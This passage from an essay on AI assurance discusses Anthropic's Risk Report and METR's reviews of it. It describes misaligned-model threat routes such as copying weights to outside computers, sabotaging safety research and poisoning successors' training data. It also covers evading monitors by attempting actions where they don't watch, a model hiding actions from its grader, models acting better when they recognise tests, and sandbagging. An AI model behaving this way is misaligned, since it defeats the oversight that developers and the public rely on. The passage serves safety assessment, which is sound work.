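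Bloomfield also wants what he calls "designed friction", deliberate pauses and questions that keep reviewers from accepting an automated result too easily. He suggests several ways to test a reviewer:

- Give her a plausible but flawed argument generated by a machine, and see whether she finds the flaw.
- Have her turn a formal argument into an ordinary narrative.
- Take away the AI assistant and ask her to defend the case alone.

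The tests are the most valuable part of the proposal, because people are bad at judging their own understanding. Some of Kaur and colleagues' participants, for example, would have written confident statements. The best support for designed friction is that Sankaranarayanan's novices did better at maintaining code if they had been made to explain it first.

Bloomfield describes all this as preliminary, and nobody has yet tried it on a real approval. It could easily become more of the paperwork he complains about, especially if people have language models write their statements. It would also add work for reviewers who are already short of time. A regulator could start with the planted flaws alone, which would take few resources and produce a score.

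None of this makes a network easier to explain, but it does make the lack of an explanation more visible. A reviewer who has to justify her belief that a language model has no harmful aims would soon find out how much of that belief rests on the model's good behaviour in tests.

### Reviewing a frontier model

Anthropic has tried to set out that belief as an argument in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the models it had on 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it calls Model 2. One part of the report considers whether a misaligned model, one with aims its developers didn't intend, could use its access inside an organisation to do catastrophic harm. It lists eight ways this might happen. For example, the model might copy its own weights to outside computers, sabotage safety research or plant faults in the training data of later models.

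The argument has eight claims. Anthropic accepts that its models show some misalignment but claims the kinds it knows about would do little harm. It thinks the models are very unlikely to have a severe, widespread misalignment that it hasn't noticed. It also expects to catch most harmful attempts in time.

Much of this depends on the first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately get round the company's oversight. Anthropic has looked for severe misalignment and not found it, and that is good evidence only if it would have found it. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is severely misaligned. If the tests would expose such a model 90% of the time, a clean result cuts the suspicion to

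(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 1%.

If the model can fool the tests 70% of the time, the same clean result leaves it at 7%, hardly lower than before.

METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

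Limited capability is a good argument for a model's safety because it applies whatever the model's goals are, even if nobody knows them. To run itself secretly on outside computers, a model would have to find its weights, get them past the company's security, find and pay for hardware, and go unnoticed throughout. If that takes ten steps and the model completes each one 70% of the time, it succeeds about 3% of the time. But at 95% per step, it would succeed 60% of the time. Since the length of software task that models can complete is growing about tenfold a year, this argument may not hold for long.

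METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of Claude Opus 4's limited capabilities. In March 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6, it again agreed, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It also worried that the model might behave better in tests because it recognised them, and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. Weeks without a major incident are some evidence of safety, but they are very little evidence against a failure that might happen once in ten years, or against a model that is waiting for a better opportunity.

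The October reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples that the company had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Weaker monitoring matters because Anthropic expects a misaligned model to try more than once and to be caught at least once. If monitors have a 20% chance of catching each attempt, the chance of catching at least one of 15 is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. That calculation treats the attempts as independent, but a model that knows where the monitors are could make all 15 attempts in places they don't cover.

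Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part, but removed nothing. METR had extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the next part of the report, on AI that automates AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low there too, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

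Examining models' internals has so far been better at revealing problems than at ruling them out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic's interpretability tools found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation in Mythos Preview, a model from April, while it was doing things it wasn't supposed to. During one training episode, the model worked out how to hide its actions from the grader without mentioning this in its visible reasoning. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic says the final model is greatly improved.

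But the absence of such a finding doesn't prove much. In September, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as it found after Claude models broke into real computer systems. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including an impossible hacking exercise. The same month, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, pointed out more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so outside auditors don't yet have much to verify.

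### When a claim depends on the internals

An engineer doesn't need an explanation of a component's internals when she can state a claim in terms of quantities she can measure. She can prove that a collision-avoidance network never gives a certain answer for inputs in a certain range, or use a guard to enforce a boundary. If failures are common enough to count and conditions stay the same, she can estimate how often a component fails by testing it. In each case, she thoroughly understands the property, the guard or the test conditions rather than the internals.

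Some claims are about why a model gives an answer. One example is the claim that the pneumonia model rates a patient as low risk because her illness is mild, not because patients like her usually get intensive care. Accuracy figures can't support this claim when the test data contain the same pattern. A clinical trial could, and so could an explanation of what the model relies on. An explanation would usually be quicker and put no patients at risk, but it isn't strictly necessary. The York engineers wanted both for their ventilator model.

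Claims about situations that nobody can set up in advance are much harder to support without examining a model's internals. Suppose two language models give identical answers in every test, but one would sabotage its successor if it were sure that nobody was watching. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish them. Before the sabotage, the only available differences are in their weights and activations, or in their training histories. Anthropic's claim that it has not missed a severe misalignment is of this kind, and so is any claim that a model reports its own aims honestly.

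Claims that a model isn't capable of something avoid this problem only if the model performs as well as it can when testers ask it to try. In the sandbagging game, auditors looking for models that hid their abilities lost, so even the argument that METR's review mainly relied on may eventually need evidence from the model's internals. Until that evidence is good enough to support a safety case, a developer can restrict what the model can access, so that the case doesn't depend on the model's goals.
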